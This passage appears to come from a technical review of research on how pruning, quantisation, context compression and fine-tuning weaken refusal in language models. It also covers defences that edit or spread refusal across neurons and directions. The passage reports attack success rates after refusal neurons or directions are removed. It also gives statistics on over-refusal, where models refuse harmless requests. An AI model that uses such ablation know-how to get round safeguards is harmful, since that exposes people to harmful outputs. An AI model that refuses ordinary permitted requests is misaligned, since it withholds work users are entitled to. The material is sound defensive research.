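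Suppose compression flips a random 5 per cent of outcomes. A model that answers 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly will then get 68 right on average. A model that refuses 99 of 100 harmful requests will refuse about 94. The same disturbance lowers refusal by more than twice as many points and makes harmful answers almost six times as common. The real effect on firm refusals is probably smaller, since the same paper cites evidence that uncertain answers flip 3 to 11 times as often as confident ones.

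Heavy pruning can damage refusal and ability together. *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026) counted coherent refusals separately from gibberish and found that refusal deteriorated sharply between 30 and 50 per cent pruning. Quantisation to 4 bits preserved refusal better and produced far less gibberish (1.9 per cent of outputs), so the drop in refusals under pruning was probably due in part to a loss of ability.

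The same study also tested whether removing the components it had linked to refusal had more effect than removing random ones. In a model with half of its weights pruned, the rate of coherent refusals was 32.5 per cent after 30 of the linked components were removed and 32.6 per cent after random components were removed. In this case pruning had evidently weakened refusal without making it depend on the identified components.

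Refusal may weaken even when no weights change. Some methods compress a long input before the model processes it. *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (2026) argues that these methods preserve the input's meaning but may weaken the activity along refusal directions that normally triggers a refusal.

Researchers could test whether concentration is the cause by training copies of one model to refuse equally reliably, with refusal concentrated in some copies and spread out in others. They could then compress all the copies by the same amount and check whether the concentrated ones lose refusal sooner.

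### Models that reason but don't stop

Compression can disrupt a behaviour before it disrupts the ability behind it. In *To Reason but Not to Stop*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) pruned models that write out long chains of reasoning. Many of the pruned models repeated themselves until they reached the length limit, often after they had found the right answer.

Pruning 60 rather than 50 per cent of the weights in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B raised the share of unfinished answers from 3.8 to 16.8 per cent on mathematics problems that the unpruned model had solved. The share of answers that were finished but wrong rose only from 4.5 to 5.4 per cent.

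With 60 per cent of its weights removed, the pruned model could still predict when to stop if it was given the original model's reasoning. At the point where the original had stopped, it gave the stop marker a probability of more than 92 per cent. It rarely reached such a point in its own reasoning. At 70 per cent pruning, the probability in the same test fell to about 4 per cent, so the stopping mechanism itself had weakened.

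To help the models finish, Nguyen and colleagues computed the difference in mean activations between continuations of the same text that stopped and ones that looped. They then added this vector at one layer. The table shows results for the same model on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems.

| Model | Answers finished | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unpruned | 83.7% | 59.2% |
| 60% of weights removed | 34.2% | 14.7% |
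| The same, with repeated phrases blocked | 50.0% | 14.7% |
| The same, with steering | 50.5% | 19.5% |

Steering restored only part of the lost accuracy. Retraining the remaining weights raised accuracy to 33.4 per cent, though some of the gain may be because the training data came from a larger model.

On mathematics problems, steering turned 36 per cent of this model's unfinished answers into correct ones. Simply running the pruned models again fixed 17 per cent on average across three model sizes, so part of the improvement is due to chance.

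The study shows that a mechanism can remain intact after compression and still fail because the rest of the model no longer activates it. However, the study looked at stopping rather than refusal, and it didn't measure how many neurons control stopping.

### Why fine-tuning gets around frozen weights

Something similar may happen to refusal during fine-tuning. In the freezing test described earlier, training on harmless data removed nearly all refusals even when the weights most important for refusal couldn't change, so it must have done so by changing other weights.

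We can see how harmless training might weaken refusal without targeting any particular part. Let g be the gradient of the loss on the new task and h the gradient of the loss on refusals, both with respect to all the trained weights. A small training step of size η changes the refusal loss by approximately

−η (g · h)

If g = (1, −2) and h = (1, 1), the dot product is −1, so a step of 0.1 raises the refusal loss by 0.1. The dot product sums contributions from every weight, so many tiny conflicts can raise the loss as much as a few large ones.

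In *NeuronGuard*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) measured a similar dot product while fine-tuning Llama to classify the sentiment of film reviews. It was negative in a large fraction of steps. This is weaker evidence of conflict than it seems, because two unrelated gradients would have a negative dot product about half the time.

### Repairing a few neurons

Defenders can use concentration too, by editing only the parts that matter. Liang and colleagues edited safety neurons to make refusal in other languages resemble refusal in English. They looked for a change ΔW to the neurons' input weights that minimises

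‖XΔW − D‖² + γ‖ZΔW‖² + λ‖ΔW‖²

Here X contains the neurons' inputs on harmful prompts in the other language, D is the gap between the neurons' current values and their values in English, and Z contains the inputs on harmless prompts. The first term reduces the gap, the second preserves behaviour on harmless prompts, and the third keeps the change small. The researchers made the change low-rank and computed it directly, without gradient-based training.

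The edit depends on the difference between harmful and harmless inputs. For example, with a single weight, a harmful input of 2, a gap of 1 and λ set to zero, the best change to the weight is 0.5 if the harmless input is zero, which closes the whole gap. If the harmless input is also 2 and γ is 1, the best change is 0.25, which closes half the gap.

Across 1,878 requests in six languages, the edit cut Qwen2.5-7B's unsafe answers from 234 to 107. Accuracy fell from 32.0 to 31.6 per cent on multilingual mathematics and from 49.4 to 49.2 per cent on general knowledge. MPO, a method that trains the model, left 66 unsafe answers, and combining it with the edit left 25.

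The edit made some results worse. Unsafe answers in Hebrew rose from 109 to 115 out of 313 in Llama-3.2-1B and from 39 to 46 in the 3B version. In the smallest Qwen model, accuracy on mathematics fell from 7.8 to 5.3 per cent. These ability tests don't measure whether the edited models refuse harmless requests more often.

Removing weights to make a model safer can be much more damaging. In *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026), removing 3 per cent of the weights in one pass cut a usefulness score from 8.07 to 2.70 and made the model only modestly safer. Removing weights in several rounds balanced safety and usefulness better. Over-refusal also matters, because one competing method in the study eliminated unsafe answers but refused every harmless prompt too.

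A defender can also monitor safety-critical weights for signs of an attack. GradSafe, one of the methods that Gao, Quan and colleagues tested, checks each incoming prompt for suspicious gradients on these weights. In Llama, it cut the average success rate of five kinds of jailbreak prompt from 25 to 11 per cent, while accuracy on ordinary tasks fell by about 2 points. But when the researchers disabled safety neurons directly, GradSafe reduced harmful answers only from 89 to 72 per cent.

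### Spreading refusal over more neurons

Another approach is to train a model to refuse while its most important refusal neurons are switched off. Xie and colleagues switched off the top 8,000 throughout training and randomly switched off 15 per cent of the others at each step, so that refusal couldn't come to depend on another small group. They also trained on harmless requests to preserve the model's other abilities. After training, they switched all the neurons back on.

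The table shows the share of harmful requests answered after the researchers removed each finished model's main refusal neurons.

| Additional training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma 7B | Phi-4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 89% | 56% | 20% | 87% |
| Only the safety neurons | 87% | 53% | 67% | 87% |
| General safety training | 78% | 7% | 7% | 41% |
| Safety neurons frozen | 58% | 6% | 7% | 22% |
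| Main refusal neurons switched off | 3% | 2% | 4% | 1% |

Training only the safety neurons gave almost no protection and made Gemma much more fragile, as we'd expect if this training concentrated refusal further. The last method worked best in every model, but switching neurons off isn't the main reason, because in Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, or using only one of the two kinds of disturbance, also cut harmful answers to 7–12 per cent.

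The method caused no visible loss of ability. In Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on school mathematics rose from 74 to 81 per cent, perhaps because the harmless training data included reasoning problems. In a separate test, the protected Qwen model answered every harmless request, and the protected Llama model answered 92.5 per cent of them.

Spreading refusal over more neurons didn't always spread it over more directions. After researchers removed the refusal direction, the original Qwen model answered 96 per cent of harmful requests and the protected version answered 92 per cent. For Llama, the figures were 42 and 5 per cent. Qwen's additional neurons probably still write along the original direction, like the five backups in the earlier example.

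Gao, Quan and colleagues built similar protection into fine-tuning for ordinary tasks. They switched off 5 per cent of the neurons in each layer while training the model to refuse, and chose a new set every 200 steps. When they later disabled safety neurons, 2 to 4 per cent of the protected models' answers were harmful, compared with 81 to 89 per cent for unprotected models. With a fixed set, the figure for Llama was 29 per cent instead of 4.

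The protection lowered accuracy by about 3 percentage points on average across three models and four tasks. The largest drop was 7 points, for Qwen on school mathematics. These tasks don't measure whether the models refuse harmless requests.

The paper also includes a proof that the method lowers an upper bound on the attack success rate, but the proof doesn't model redundancy. It assumes that an attacker can exploit each of s safety neurons with probability α, and that one success is enough:

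probability of success = 1 − (1 − α)ˢ

If an attacker can exploit each neuron with probability α = 0.05, the probability of exploiting at least one of s neurons, 1 − (1 − α)ˢ, is 40 per cent for 10 neurons and 99.4 per cent for 100. By this formula, spreading refusal over more neurons makes a model less safe unless training protects the additional ones. If any one neuron were enough to maintain refusal, an attacker would have to exploit all of them, and the probability would be αˢ. The experiments are better evidence for the method than the proof is.

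### Spreading refusal over more directions

Refusal-feature adversarial training (ReFAT) works with directions instead of neurons. It trains a model to keep refusing when one refusal direction is removed. DeepRefusal, a later method, removes the direction at random layers and tokens. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* goes further by repeatedly finding a new refusal direction, removing it along with all the earlier ones, and training the model to refuse without them.

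The table compares this method with four others, averaged over five models. The first column of results shows the success rate of six kinds of prompt written to get around refusals. The second shows how often the models answered harmless requests that sound harmful.

| Training | Attack success | Harmless requests answered | Accuracy | Conversation score (out of 10) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
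| None | 28.4% | 92% | 63.4% | 6.6 |
| Recovering from a harmful start | 11.1% | 59% | 55.4% | 4.9 |
| Adversarial changes to embeddings | 4.5% | 46% | 62.7% | 5.6 |
| Adversarial changes to activations | 2.1% | 61% | 62.1% | 5.9 |
| DeepRefusal | 3.3% | 60% | 62.8% | 5.8 |
| Several refusal directions | 1.6% | 80% | 62.9% | 6.3 |

Accuracy hardly fell, so the main side effect was over-refusal. Llama2-7B answered 46 per cent of the suspicious-sounding requests after training, down from 72 per cent, while Qwen2.5-14B answered slightly more than before. The comparison with other methods may slightly favour this method, because its training data included other requests from the same benchmark.

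It is also unclear whether redundancy explains the low attack success rate. Adversarially changing activations does not deliberately create several directions, yet it did almost as well, and the 0.4-point difference was not statistically significant. The new method's clearer advantage is fewer refusals of harmless requests.

There is better evidence of redundancy inside the trained models. In Llama3-8B, removing all ten directions found during training raised harmful answers only from 0 to 1 per cent. In a variant trained with only the latest direction removed at each round, removing all ten raised harmful answers to 97 per cent. That variant had also learned several directions that could trigger refusal, but it almost never refused without them.

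The final round of training had already taught the model to refuse with those ten directions missing, so the test largely repeats the training conditions. It doesn't rule out that refusal now depends on an eleventh direction. Only the first five directions were noticeably active on harmful prompts, so the model probably has fewer than ten working backup directions.
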